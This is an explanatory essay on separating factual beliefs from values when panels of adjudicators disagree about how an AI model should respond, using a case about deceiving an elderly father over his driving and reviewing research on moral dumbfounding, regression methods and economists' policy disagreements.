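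Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in two large public discussions and found that vaguer statements did not win broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. But these were members of the public voting on finished statements, not drafters who had to agree on a text, so the result doesn't rule out the objection.

In the father's case, half of the drafters may have wanted to protect third parties' safety and the other half their freedom to choose, and both halves could accept the word "interests". To test for this, the developer can write one version of the rule that forbids helping users endanger a third party's life or health, and another that forbids helping users override a competent adult's choices. The adjudicators first say what each version requires. If both are clear, all ten will say that the first allows the model to help and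 the second does not. They then say which version belongs in the guidance.

If nine of the ten choose the same version, the drafters probably just picked a poor word. If the panel splits 6 to 4 again, the word was hiding a real disagreement. Rewording alone would not have revealed it, because all ten would read either version the same way, and anyone checking only for consistency would accept whichever version they tried first. The original wording is also worth offering as a third choice, since some adjudicators may want to leave room for unforeseen cases.

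A split over which version to adopt could still be about facts. Some of the four may choose the version that protects choices because they value freedom more than safety. Others may choose it because they expect a rule protecting only life and health to lead the model to help controlling relatives far more often than worried ones.

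## Asking adjudicators what they expect to happen

The votes can't show which of these reasons moved the four, so the developer has to ask them what they expect.

The developer first lists the consequences that could matter, asks each adjudicator how likely each one is, and compares the answers of those who said "help" with the answers of those who said "decline". The developer then picks a consequence on which the two groups' estimates differ, either tells the adjudicators to assume it will or won't happen or gives them evidence about it, and collects new verdicts. If most of the split disappears, the disagreement was mostly factual.

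### Comparing the two groups

Take the father with failing eyesight and a clear mind. All ten adjudicators have the same description and read the rule the same way, but they still split 6 to 4. Suppose each of them estimates the chance of three events over the next year, first if the model helps and then if it declines. Their average answers might look like this:

| Event within a year | If the model helps: the six | If the model helps: the four | If the model declines: the six | If the model declines: the four |
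|---|---|---|---|---|
| The father gives up driving | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| He finds out that his child disabled the car | 20% | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| He injures someone in a crash | 3% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

The two groups agree about how likely the father is to crash if he keeps driving, but the six expect the plan to cut that risk by 7 percentage points, and the four expect a cut of only 2. A developer who asked only about the risk if he keeps driving would have found no difference between the groups.

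Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, used the same layout for dilemmas in which a decision-maker can kill one person to save five. They asked how likely the five were to survive and the one to die if the decision-maker acted, and how likely the five were to die and the one to survive if the decision-maker didn't.

Each estimate should come with a range. One of the four might put the chance that the father finds out at 70% but consider anything from 30% to 90% reasonable, while another also says 70% but considers only 65% to 75% reasonable. Good evidence is more likely to change the first person's mind.

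In the second stage, the developer could add that the father will certainly stop driving and never learn why the car failed. If the four now say "help", they had declined because they expected the plan to go wrong. The developer should also try the opposite version, in which the father has the car repaired the next day and learns what his child did, to see whether the six switch to "decline". As with Ann and Ben, people can agree under one set of shared beliefs but still disagree under the other.

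### Stipulations that people reject

People often don't accept what the developer stipulates, though all of this assumes that they do. Researchers who write moral dilemmas usually state that an action "will" save five people and assume that readers take this as certain. In an earlier experiment by Shou and a colleague, readers' average estimates of how likely the stated outcomes were fell well below 100%. Joshua Greene and others had also found that people were less willing to endorse an action if they expected it to turn out worse in real life than in the story. They called this "unconscious realism".

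Shou and colleagues had 84 people judge 18 common dilemmas and estimate the probabilities in each. People's choices correlated with their own estimates, both when the killing was up close, such as pushing someone to their death, and when it was at a distance. Two people could therefore read the same sentence about the outcome, disagree about whether to kill one person, and appear to have different values when they expected different results.

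The word "will" causes part of the trouble. In a second study, people were less inclined to kill the one when the text stated that the outcomes "will" happen than when it gave their probability as 100%. Earlier research by Teigen and Filkuková suggests that many people use "will" for what they expect rather than what they consider certain. A developer should therefore write "there is no chance that the father will find out" instead of "the father will not find out". This sentence should go in a separate note from the developer, because adjudicators who see it in the user's message may read it as the hopeful forecast of someone who wants the model's help.

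### Julie and Mark

Clearer wording won't help if people don't believe the stipulated fact. Moral psychologists have long disagreed about whether this happens with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark. On a summer trip through France, the two decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, and decide not to do it again. They keep it a secret, which makes them feel even closer.

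The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported in 2000 on interviews with 31 University of Virginia students about a story in which two siblings, Julie and Mark, have sex. They wrote the story so that nobody is harmed, and an interviewer argued against the students' reasons for condemning what the siblings did. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point out that the couple had used contraception. The share of students who thought it was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, and the rest still condemned it. Haidt later wrote that many people eventually admit they have no explanation and fall back on "I just know it's wrong."

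Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt explained it by proposing that people feel a flash of revulsion, judge the act wrong because of it, and look for reasons afterwards. His doctoral research, *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, is consistent with this. Brazilians and Americans judged victimless but offensive acts, such as eating a dead pet dog, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. If most verdicts on AI behavior came about like this, asking adjudicators what they expect to happen would be of little use.

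In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had a good reason, which was that they didn't believe the story. In their first study, 24 undergraduates read it and rated how believable they found four of its assurances, from 0 to 100, but weren't asked whether the act was wrong.

| Assurance | Average believability |
|---|---|
| They will keep it a secret | 83 |
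| They will never do it again | 37 |
| It will not harm their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

Sixteen of the 24 rated at least one assurance at 10 or lower, and nobody rated all four above 40.

Haidt could have replied that the interviewer's arguments were meant to remove such doubts. For the second study, Royzman and colleagues therefore interviewed 28 undergraduates much as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one condemned the act. They could choose reasons from a list of five possible harms and add their own, and then the interviewer told them it was a given that "no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 who heard this after condemning the act changed their verdict. However, the average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just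 felt it was wrong.

These 21 students met Haidt's standards for being dumbfounded, but all of them said no when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Most of those asked about the inconsistency said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would occur. The interviewer's argument had changed what they were willing to say but had hardly changed their beliefs about Julie and Mark.

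The study also shows why a developer needs to ask both sides about their beliefs. Five of the seven students who did not condemn the act also expected some bad consequence, so this expectation does little to explain their disagreement with the others. Beliefs about the relationship differed much more between the two groups. Of the 21 students who condemned the act, 19 couldn't believe that it would do the relationship no harm, compared with one of the other seven.

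In the third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason. They surveyed 53 undergraduates over a semester. In the first survey, 68% said the act was not OK. Four weeks later, the students said whether they could believe the assurances about the relationship and the consequences. They also chose between two principles: that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone, or that it is wrong even if it harms nobody. A student who chose the second principle had a reason to condemn Julie and Mark whatever happened to them.

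Only 14 students accepted both assurances and thought that breaking a norm is wrong only when it does harm. Four of them had condemned the act, and the researchers interviewed all four. One withdrew her verdict, another changed her mind about the principle, and a third explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict and couldn't or wouldn't resolve the contradiction, so Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or 1.9%.

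That figure makes the phenomenon look rarer than it may be, since most of the 53 could never have counted as dumbfounded. Of the 14 who could, four condemned the act before the interviews. The groups were also small and made up of students from psychology courses. Still, the main result is hard to dismiss. Most of the students who condemned Julie and Mark did not accept a factual premise of the story, and the original interviews could not have detected this.

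### Harm that might have happened

Someone can also believe that Julie and Mark came to no harm and still condemn them for taking the risk, just as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tested this with a version of the story in which Julie and Mark are first cousins, and with a story about a lab assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a donated body. In the first experiment, 238 people rated how likely it was that each act could have had harmful consequences, and then how wrong the act was. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the lab assistant. In two further experiments with about 200 people each, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 across six stories.

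Disgust was an even better predictor than perceived risk in five of those six stories. In the story about the cousins, for example, disgust had a correlation of 0.80 with the verdict, compared with 0.61 for risk. Royzman and colleagues had instead found that disgust no longer predicted verdicts once they accounted for beliefs about the relationship, but they measured disgust by asking about nausea, gagging and loss of appetite. Neither result rules out that disgust and beliefs both matter.

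The developer should stipulate the risk at the time of the request rather than the outcome. Even if an adjudicator is told that "the father never found out," the child may have recklessly risked his trust, and the adjudicator may decline for that reason. The model also has to answer before anyone knows the outcome.

### Condemnation that still has no explanation

McHugh, McGann and colleagues think Royzman and colleagues explained away too much. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, they point out that people may agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their verdict. In their example, a man turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway, he says, "Yeah exactly!", even though the crowd is not why he declined.

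McHugh and colleagues also object to the final interviews. Royzman and colleagues had blamed the original result on social pressure, but an interviewer who points out a contradiction also puts people under pressure to be consistent. Without those interviews the count would have been 4 in 53, which McHugh and colleagues calculate is significantly above zero.

In McHugh and colleagues' own three studies, people read the original story and some counterarguments online, then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted the last answer as dumbfounding. They first excluded everyone whose answers to Royzman's questions indicated a reason to condemn the act. They then applied a stricter rule, excluding people only if they had also written that reason in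 their own words. In the second and third studies, a belief about harm counted as a reason only if the person also applied it to other risky activities, such as boxing.

| Study | Everyone | After Royzman's exclusions | After the stricter exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| Second | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| Third | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

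The boxing test seems too strict. Only one of the 111 people in the second study passed it, unsurprisingly, since hardly anyone thinks that every activity with a risk of harm is wrong. Someone can condemn Julie and Mark but accept the risks of boxing because they see some good in the sport that they don't see in what the couple did. A person may also hold a belief without writing it down when asked for reasons.

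The third study is harder to dismiss even under Royzman's own rule, because 9 of the 84 people who had neither kind of reason still said the act was wrong and that they couldn't say why. A developer should expect a few verdicts like this, which don't show what an adjudicator values. It's a separate question whether the reasons other people give are the real ones.

### Order, numbers and lists

These studies also show how much the answers depend on how researchers ask. For example, asking people for their beliefs before their verdict can change the verdict. In their last experiment, with 636 people, Stanley and colleagues had some read three ways an act could have caused harm but didn't. Others read three neutral ways things could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Those who read about possible harms judged the act more severely, by 0.47 points on a seven-point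 scale in the cousins case and 0.35 in the lab assistant case.

If the questions come after the verdict, people may adjust their estimates to defend it. To check for this, Shou and colleagues repeated four of their dilemmas with a third option that nearly everyone should prefer, such as a ventilation lockdown that stops toxic fumes from reaching anyone. A person who picks that option no longer has a reason to defend killing or not killing, so a change in the estimates would suggest that people had been adjusting them to justify their verdicts. Because adding any third option might shift the estimates, another version added one that nobody should want. For the father's car, the attractive option could be a doctor he trusts who has offered to talk to him about driving.

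A simpler method is to delay the belief questions. In their third study, Royzman and colleagues asked them four weeks after the verdict, partly to reduce this kind of justification, and in their first study they asked for no verdict at all. A developer could do both, asking one panel for verdicts first and beliefs some weeks later, and asking a second panel only the belief questions. If the second panel's estimates are much closer together than the first's, giving a verdict may have widened the gap between the two sides' estimates.

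Probabilities are better than words such as "unlikely", which people interpret differently. In the case of the car, two people who both say the father "might" find out could mean 10% and 60%, and only 60% may be high enough to make them decline. Probabilities are also better than a yes or no. In their second and third studies, Royzman and colleagues asked students whether they were "able to believe" an assurance. A student who saw a 30% chance of damage to the relationship could reasonably have answered either way.

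A single score that combines a belief with confidence can also hide information. Royzman and colleagues asked students whether the act would have a negative (−1), positive (+1) or no effect (0) in the real world, and multiplied each answer by the student's confidence from 0 to 100. The average was −68, so the students were fairly sure the act would do harm. But a student who was certain it would have no effect would have scored 0, the same as one who guessed "negative" with no confidence. The developer should keep the estimate and the range separate.

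Finally, the developer can ask adjudicators to name the consequences themselves or give them a list of consequences to consider. In the third study by McHugh and colleagues, 418 of the 502 people gave at least one answer to Royzman's fixed questions that counted as a reason to condemn the act. Only 208 of them had also written the matching reason in a blank box. The fixed questions may have reminded the others of something they already believed, or given them the idea.

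It makes sense to start with an open question, such as "What do you think would happen next?", and then have everyone estimate how likely each outcome on the same list is, so that the developer can compare the two groups. The list should include good outcomes as well as bad ones. If it contained only the father's anger, a broken relationship and a repair bill, the panel would probably give more "decline" verdicts the next time it judged the case.

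### Assumptions about how the world works

Psychologists who study moral development call beliefs of this kind informational assumptions. Two parents may want the same things for their children but disagree about spanking because only one of them thinks it teaches a child anything. *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (Wainryb, 1991) examines the role of these assumptions in moral disagreement.

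Researchers disagree about how much factual assumptions affect moral judgments. Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, tried to change American liberals' and conservatives' assumptions by changing the country they had in mind. In one study, people rated how morally relevant various considerations were while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the other, they read about a government violating a minority's rights, and the government was American, Iranian or that of an invented country, Kasbara. Neither change made a significant difference to liberals' or conservatives' judgments, and Rampy concluded that the judgments came mostly from intuition. But changing the country may change many beliefs or none, and a belief that violating people's rights is wrong shouldn't depend much on where it happens. The result is therefore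 weak evidence about what would happen if a developer changed one specific belief on which a verdict depends.

Knowing an adjudicator's country doesn't replace asking what they expect to happen, either. Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture*, criticizes psychologists who treat each culture as having a single moral outlook, and argues that people within a culture often disagree about its practices and interpret the same situation differently. Suppose the six who would help the user with the car mostly come from one country and the four from another. The reason for the split might be that one of the countries has good buses and a father there can manage without a car, but someone who knew only the adjudicators' countries could mistake it for a difference in attitudes toward the elderly.

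Supplying evidence is the other way to change an assumption. Unlike a stipulation, it can change what people actually believe, but it has to address the right belief. Scott and Gershoff (2020) concluded from an experiment on teaching parents online about spanking that such efforts are likely to work only if they deal directly with what parents already believe (*Negative Effects Of Physical Punishment On A Child*). In the father's case, figures on crashes among drivers with poor eyesight would be irrelevant, because both groups already put the risk at 10%. The developer needs evidence on what older drivers do when their car won't start.

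The evidence must also be real. In a 1980 experiment that Royzman and colleagues describe, people read invented cases suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then told them that the cases were worthless as evidence, but most of the effect on their beliefs remained. A developer who tests a panel with made-up statistics can't count on correcting the panel's beliefs before the next case.

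### Checking belief before blaming values

In the earlier case with the 6 to 4 split, the count becomes 8 to 2 after the developer tells the panel that there is no chance that the father will drive again or find out about the plan. Before recording the last two "decline" verdicts as a value disagreement, the developer should ask all ten adjudicators, "When you gave this verdict, how likely did you think it was that he would find out?"

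One of the two answers 0% and says that nobody should trick a competent adult, even if the adult never finds out. This adjudicator disagrees with the eight about values. The other answers 40%, because she has never known a family secret to last. She rejects the stipulation, so the developer still doesn't know whether she disagrees with the eight about anything except the odds.

Her answer doesn't prove that disbelief caused her verdict. People can find a story far-fetched and still judge it as written, although Royzman and colleagues cite much research showing that people are bad at setting aside what they think they know. The developer needs a version of the case that she can believe. One way is to explain why the father won't find out, perhaps by adding that his mechanic has agreed to say the car is beyond repair. But this brings a second person into the deceit, which may raise new objections.

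The developer may do better to ask her to assume a probability instead of a certainty. To compare people's values, the developer needs them to share a belief, but the belief doesn't have to be extreme. The six originally put the chance that the father finds out at 20%, which she will probably find easier to accept than zero. If she accepts 20% and still declines to help when the others would help at the same odds, her beliefs about whether he finds out no longer explain the difference. The developer should then check her other estimates, such as whether he would stop driving.

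The developer could leave out everyone who rejects the stipulation, but might then need a much larger panel. Only 14 of Royzman's 53 students passed all the checks, and at that rate a developer would need about 38 adjudicators to end up with ten. Leaving people out can also distort the result, because those who accept a stipulation may have different values from those who don't. About 17 of the 53 students could believe that Julie and Mark's act would have no bad consequences. At least 14 of those 17 held that breaking a norm is wrong only if it does harm, compared with 58% of the whole group. By keeping only the students who believed the stipulation, the researchers also removed most of those who would have condemned the act on principle. A developer who did the same in the father's case might lose the adjudicators who object most to the deception, and conclude that the panel's values were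 closer than they are.

Adjudicators may disbelieve a stipulation partly because of their verdict, since people who think an act is wrong tend to assume that it does harm. A low believability rating is therefore a reason to retest the case with a more credible stipulation, but it does not yet prove that the disagreement is about facts.

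## Measuring how much beliefs and values each explain

Retesting a case with a more credible stipulation can take several rounds, so a developer with hundreds of hard cases can't retest them all. It is quicker to ask a large panel about its beliefs, its values and its verdicts on many cases, then check whether beliefs or values better predict the verdicts. The result describes the panel as a whole, so it won't show why a particular adjudicator declined.

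### Predicting verdicts

For the father's car, the developer could have each adjudicator rate the request from 0 (the model should certainly decline) to 100 (it should certainly help), because a plain "help" or "decline" hides how close someone came to the other verdict. A belief question might ask how many percentage points the plan would take off the risk of a crash. A values question might ask how acceptable it is to deceive a competent adult for his own good. Regression, the standard technique for this, finds the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with which this equation comes closest to the actual ratings:

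rating = *a* + *b* × belief + *c* × value

The fit, written *R*², is the share of the variation in ratings that the equation accounts for. The developer calculates it with beliefs alone, with values alone and with both. Subtracting the values-only fit from the combined fit gives the share that only beliefs explain, and subtracting the beliefs-only fit from the combined fit gives the share that only values explain.

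Suppose that ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with beliefs and 0.6 with values. If beliefs and values were unrelated, they would explain 0.5² = 25% and 0.6² = 36% of the variation, or 61% together. But people who accept deceiving a parent may also tend to expect the plan to work. If the correlation between those two answers is 0.4, then

*R*² = (0.5² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.44

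Only beliefs explain 8% of the variation (44% − 36%), and only values explain 19% (44% − 25%). The other 17% could belong to either. Any way of dividing it is a convention, as it was in Ben's case, where the split depended on the order of his changes of mind.

Measurement error makes this worse, because the regression attributes part of a badly measured cause's effect to a well measured cause. The table shows the results for the same example if half of the variation in the belief answers is noise.

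| Share of variation in ratings | Beliefs measured accurately | Belief answers are half noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only beliefs explain | 8% | 4% |
| Only values explain | 19% | 27% |
| Either could explain | 17% | 9% |
| Neither explains | 56% | 60% |

Both columns describe the same adjudicators, but in the second their values look almost seven times as important as their beliefs. To guard against this, the developer can ask each belief question again a few weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of answers estimates the question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that isn't noise. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability corrects for the noise. If the reliability is 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.35/√0.5, or about 0.5.

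Ten adjudicators are too few to measure how much of the disagreement beliefs and values each explain. A correlation of 0.5 among ten people has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9, while with 100 people the interval is about 0.3 to 0.6.

The shares also depend on who is on the panel, because a belief that every adjudicator holds explains none of their disagreement, even if it strongly affects their verdicts.

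### Patterns across unrelated cases

A values question can predict a judge's verdict because it is almost the same as the question about the case. Someone who has just said that deceiving a parent is wrong will probably say that the model shouldn't help someone do it. The developer can avoid this problem by measuring judges' values through their verdicts on cases on other topics.

Suppose another user wants a fake job offer to lure a brother away from a city where he gambles. If the adjudicators who declined to help with the car also decline here, they probably object to deceit, because their beliefs about car repairs have no bearing on gambling. More formally, the developer can subtract from each rating the part that beliefs predict, then check whether the remainders for the two cases correlate.

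A stable pattern of verdicts suggests that values explain them but doesn't prove it. An adjudicator who believes that family secrets always come out would decline in both cases because of that one general belief. The developer should include some cases in which discovery is impossible, so that this belief can't affect the verdict. Beliefs about unrelated facts can also go together because people get them from the same sources. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) cites polls in which 92% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of global warming, and 80% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans agreed that Russia had tried to influence the 2016 election.

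Researchers can also estimate a single adjudicator's weights with a method that the psychologist Kenneth Hammond pioneered. The adjudicator judges many versions of a case, and a regression of the judgments on the stated facts shows how much each fact counts. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe an early example, in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. An equation based on each clinician's judgments of 39 patients predicted that clinician's judgments of the other 39, with a median correlation of 0.85.

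For the father's car, the developer could write 40 versions that vary the stated risk of a crash, chance of discovery and degree of competence. Every judge gets the same facts, so if they accept them, differences in how much weight they give each fact reflect their values. The facts need to vary independently, so that a high risk of a crash doesn't always come with dementia.

The same method also measures how inconsistent people are, because an equation predicts an inconsistent judge poorly. In experiments by Berndt Brehmer that Dhami and Mumpower describe, pairs of people who weighed information differently had to agree on answers to a series of problems. Their weights became more alike over time, but they also applied them less consistently, so they kept disagreeing. Inconsistency eventually accounted for more of their disagreement than the difference in weights.

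### Why economists disagree about policy

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disagreements about economic policy usually come from different judgments about its effects. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this by surveying labor and public economists at universities with the 40 leading economics departments in the United States. They mailed two questionnaires in the summer of 1996, and 65 labor economists (39%) and 69 public economists (66%) replied.

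The economists rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor). They also gave best estimates, with 95% ranges, of quantities relevant to the proposals, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. They answered four questions about their values: two on redistributing income, one on efficiency versus equality and one on individual versus social responsibility. Fuchs and colleagues combined these four answers into one left-right score.

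The economists disagreed about as much as if they had spread their ratings evenly over the whole scale. At least three quarters of them took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher gasoline tax. Among labor economists, the median correlation between answers to a values question and ratings of a policy was 0.53, compared with 0.19 between an estimate and ratings of a policy it should be relevant to. Among public economists, the figures were 0.35 and 0.15.

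Fuchs and colleagues then ran the three regressions for each proposal. The table gives the share of variation explained for five of the 13.

| Proposal | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Eliminate affirmative action | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | 17.8% | 18.6% | 31.3% |
| Fund schools from state rather than local taxes | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |
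| Require individual savings accounts for retirement | 8.8% | 2.2% | 10.1% |

Economists' estimates of job losses from a higher minimum wage were almost unrelated to their support for raising it. Support was about one point higher for each point further left they were on the values score. Estimates did matter for affirmative action. Economists' support for ending it was 0.55 points lower for each additional percentage point of the gender pay gap they attributed to discrimination. On school funding, estimates explained more than values did, and support was 2.4 points higher for each extra point that economists expected state funding to add to test scores.

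Overall, values predicted policy ratings better than estimates did. Values had a significant effect on all six labor proposals and on four of the seven public ones, even when the regression controlled for estimates. Half of the labor economists gave their estimates before their policy ratings, and this order significantly changed the average answer to only one question, on welfare payments.

Values and estimates together explained an average of 38% of the variation in labor economics and 27% in public economics, so most of the disagreement remained unexplained. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that they may have left out some estimates that mattered. A developer shouldn't assume that either values or factual estimates account for the rest. *Fact-free gun policy?* makes this point about research that traced American attitudes toward gun control to cultural values. Those values and people's backgrounds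 together explained only 8% of the variation, so facts could still matter a lot, though much of the other 92% could also be noise.

### Whether the economists' estimates were too noisy

Fuchs and colleagues asked economists what share of wealth the richest 1% of households own. The middle half of the answers ran from 20% to 50%. The researchers had thought the question was straightforward, but they worried that economists had read it in different ways. For example, only some may have counted pensions as wealth.

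Noise of this kind makes estimates look less important than they are, but it would have to be extreme to account for the whole gap. The answers to the four values questions had a median correlation of 0.71 with each other, a rough measure of one question's reliability. For estimates to matter as much as values among labor economists, the reliability of the estimates would have to be (0.19/0.53)² × 0.71, or about 9%, which means about nine tenths of their variation would be noise. Fuchs and colleagues checked one question, on how much men's hours of work respond to wages, and calculated that different readings of it accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in estimates.

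A more serious problem is that the same belief can lead people to opposite conclusions. Suppose two economists both think that drivers will cut back sharply if gasoline costs more. This gives one a reason to oppose the tax, because she wants it to raise money with little disruption, and the other a reason to support it, because he wants less pollution. Both rely on the estimate, but across many such people its correlation with support could be zero. In the survey, estimates of how drivers would respond explained only 0.5% of the variation in support for the tax. One adjudicator may decline to help with the car because the father will probably find out, while another may count that in favor of helping, since the family would finally have to talk about his driving. The developer can look for this by adding the product of belief and value to the equation, which lets the effect of a belief depend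 on what a person cares about.

The values questions may also not have measured values. Someone may say that they care little about equality because they think redistribution does great damage to the economy. In *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), an earlier version of the paper, Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that one could also describe the answers as "non-specific" policy preferences. They reply that the values answers correlate more strongly with one another, and with policy ratings, than the policy ratings do among themselves. But we would expect the same pattern if each values answer were an average of many policy opinions, since averaging cancels out the peculiarities of single policies. They admit that they found it difficult to devise a test that would settle the matter.

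One pair of their questions comes close to such a test. The first was whether the government should redistribute more income, and the second was whether it should do so if redistribution caused no loss of efficiency. Average support was about 12 points higher on the second question among labor economists and 16 points higher among public economists, so answers to the first depended partly on how much people thought redistribution would reduce efficiency. A developer should likewise stipulate the facts in values questions, for example by asking how acceptable it is to deceive a competent adult who will certainly never find out.

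### Consensus where research is plentiful

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found much more agreement. They analyzed a survey in which the University of Chicago's business school asked 41 economists from seven leading departments whether they agreed or disagreed with 80 statements. Only 6% of the answers opposed the panel's prevailing view, and for 32 of the statements nobody opposed it. Topics with a large literature had 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers than topics with no previous research, and 8 points fewer answers against the consensus.

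Gordon and Dahl also tested whether the economists on the panel split into conservative and liberal camps across questions. They picked out statements on which concern for the poor or doubts about markets might matter, and marked the answer a believer in free markets would give. If there were two camps, some economists would consistently give that answer and others would consistently reject it. The responses were consistent with there being no camps (*p* = 0.70).

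Part of the contrast with the 1996 survey comes from how Gordon and Dahl counted disagreement. About a quarter of the answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion", which they didn't include. When they counted every answer that differed from the most common one, the disagreement rate rose from 6% to 30%.

The questions differed too. The two statements that Gordon and Dahl quote are predictions about whether the Federal Reserve's policies would raise growth and whether fracking would increase exports. Fuchs and colleagues asked what the government should do. They also cite an earlier survey of 464 economists, which found considerable consensus on mostly factual questions but a disagreement score of 0.83 (1 is an even split) on the seven questions about what "should" happen. Economists may therefore agree about what a policy does and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Gordon and Dahl did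 not measure anyone's values, so their results can't show how much values contribute to disagreement about whether to adopt a policy.

The finding about research is the useful one for a developer. Adjudicators who know good studies on what older drivers do after their car breaks down should give similar estimates, so any remaining disagreement among them is less likely to be factual. Without such studies, even experts will fall back on their general outlook.

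### Vulnerability and moral foundations

The economists' values fell along a left-right political spectrum, and psychologists disagree about what explains that divide. According to moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop, people have several distinct moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals rely mainly on the first two, while conservatives draw on all five. If so, a liberal and a conservative could agree on every fact about a case and still reach different verdicts, because the conservative gives more weight to disrespect for a father's authority.

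Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* that everyone judges acts by how much harm they seem to do, but that liberals and conservatives differ over who is especially vulnerable to harm. In eight studies, they tested a short questionnaire about four kinds of possible victim, which they call the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tended to see some as very vulnerable and others as hardly vulnerable, while conservatives saw people as more equally vulnerable. These assumptions helped explain political disagreement about issues such as abortion, immigration and policing.

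Womick and colleagues also dispute the evidence for separate foundations. In the data behind the theory's own questionnaire, loyalty and authority have a correlation of 0.88, which is hard to reconcile with two distinct mechanisms. They contrast this with an average correlation of 0.54 between single loyalty questions and loyalty as a whole, but that comparison is unfair because answers to single questions are always noisier. Their objection to the questionnaire's content is stronger. Its questions cover patriotism, church leaders and sexual purity, but Womick and colleagues cite other research finding that liberals care more than conservatives about obeying environmentalists and about the purity of nature. With different examples, the supposed divide over authority and purity might shrink or reverse.

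If Womick and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a value disagreement between liberals and conservatives could be about facts. That depends on whether assumptions about vulnerability are factual beliefs, which isn't clear. Statistics can show how often police officers get hurt at work, but not whether a sacred object can be harmed. Womick and colleagues use "harm" to mean victimization or mistreatment, and to say that someone has been mistreated is partly to say that they deserved better. They also think people perceive harm intuitively, so a strong sense that an act is wrong might make the victim seem more vulnerable.

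The developer can deal with this as it does with the word "cruel", by asking about events. Adjudicators would estimate how likely the father is to crash, lose touch with his friends or feel humiliated, instead of rating how vulnerable he is. If the estimates match and some adjudicators still call him more vulnerable than others do, they probably mean that harm to him should count for more.

Womick and colleagues report that changing people's assumptions in an experiment changed their moral judgments. This is better evidence that the assumptions matter than a correlation would be, but it doesn't show how much of the existing political disagreement comes from them. All the participants lived in the United States, and most of the samples were not nationally representative.

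### When values shape beliefs

The main objection to dividing disagreement into beliefs and values is that people adjust their beliefs to suit their values. Ringel and colleagues call one form of this "factualization", in which people construct factual-sounding justifications for moral views they already hold. Someone who thinks it inherently wrong to execute a prisoner may come to believe that executions do more harm than good. If the four adjudicators who declined expect the father to find out because they dislike the plan, their verdicts caused their estimates, and a regression that treats the estimates as a cause will overstate how much of the disagreement beliefs explain.

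In 2013, Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested whether moral views can change factual beliefs by having people read essays about whether capital punishment is inherently right or wrong. The essays contained no information about its drawbacks or benefits, but reading them changed what people believed about both. Ringel and colleagues describe a related experiment from 2015, in which people read a news story that threatened the value of nonviolence. Those who cared a lot about nonviolence became more willing to believe damaging claims about the effects of violent video games.

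People also adjust their principles. In a 2009 experiment that Ringel and colleagues describe, participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 others. For some, the man was Black and the others were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the rest, the man was white and the others were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were significantly more willing to sacrifice the white man, and they appealed mainly in the Black man's case to the principle that killing is never justified. Conservatives were more evenhanded here, but in a second study they were more forgiving of unintended civilian deaths when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did. So an adjudicator's answer to a question about principles may also depend on which case they have in mind.

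The economists' answers about values were significantly related to their estimates in 30% of the possible pairs in labor economics and 18% in public economics, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Fuchs and colleagues note that the influence could run in either direction. But the median correlations were only 0.18 and 0.15, so values can't have determined most of what these economists believed. *Culture Affects our Beliefs about Firearms, But Data are Also Important* likewise argues that culture is only one of several influences on Americans' beliefs about guns. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, points out that some biases in reading evidence are not improper. For example, an adjudicator who has watched three families fall out over a secret has some reason to doubt a study finding that secrets do no harm.

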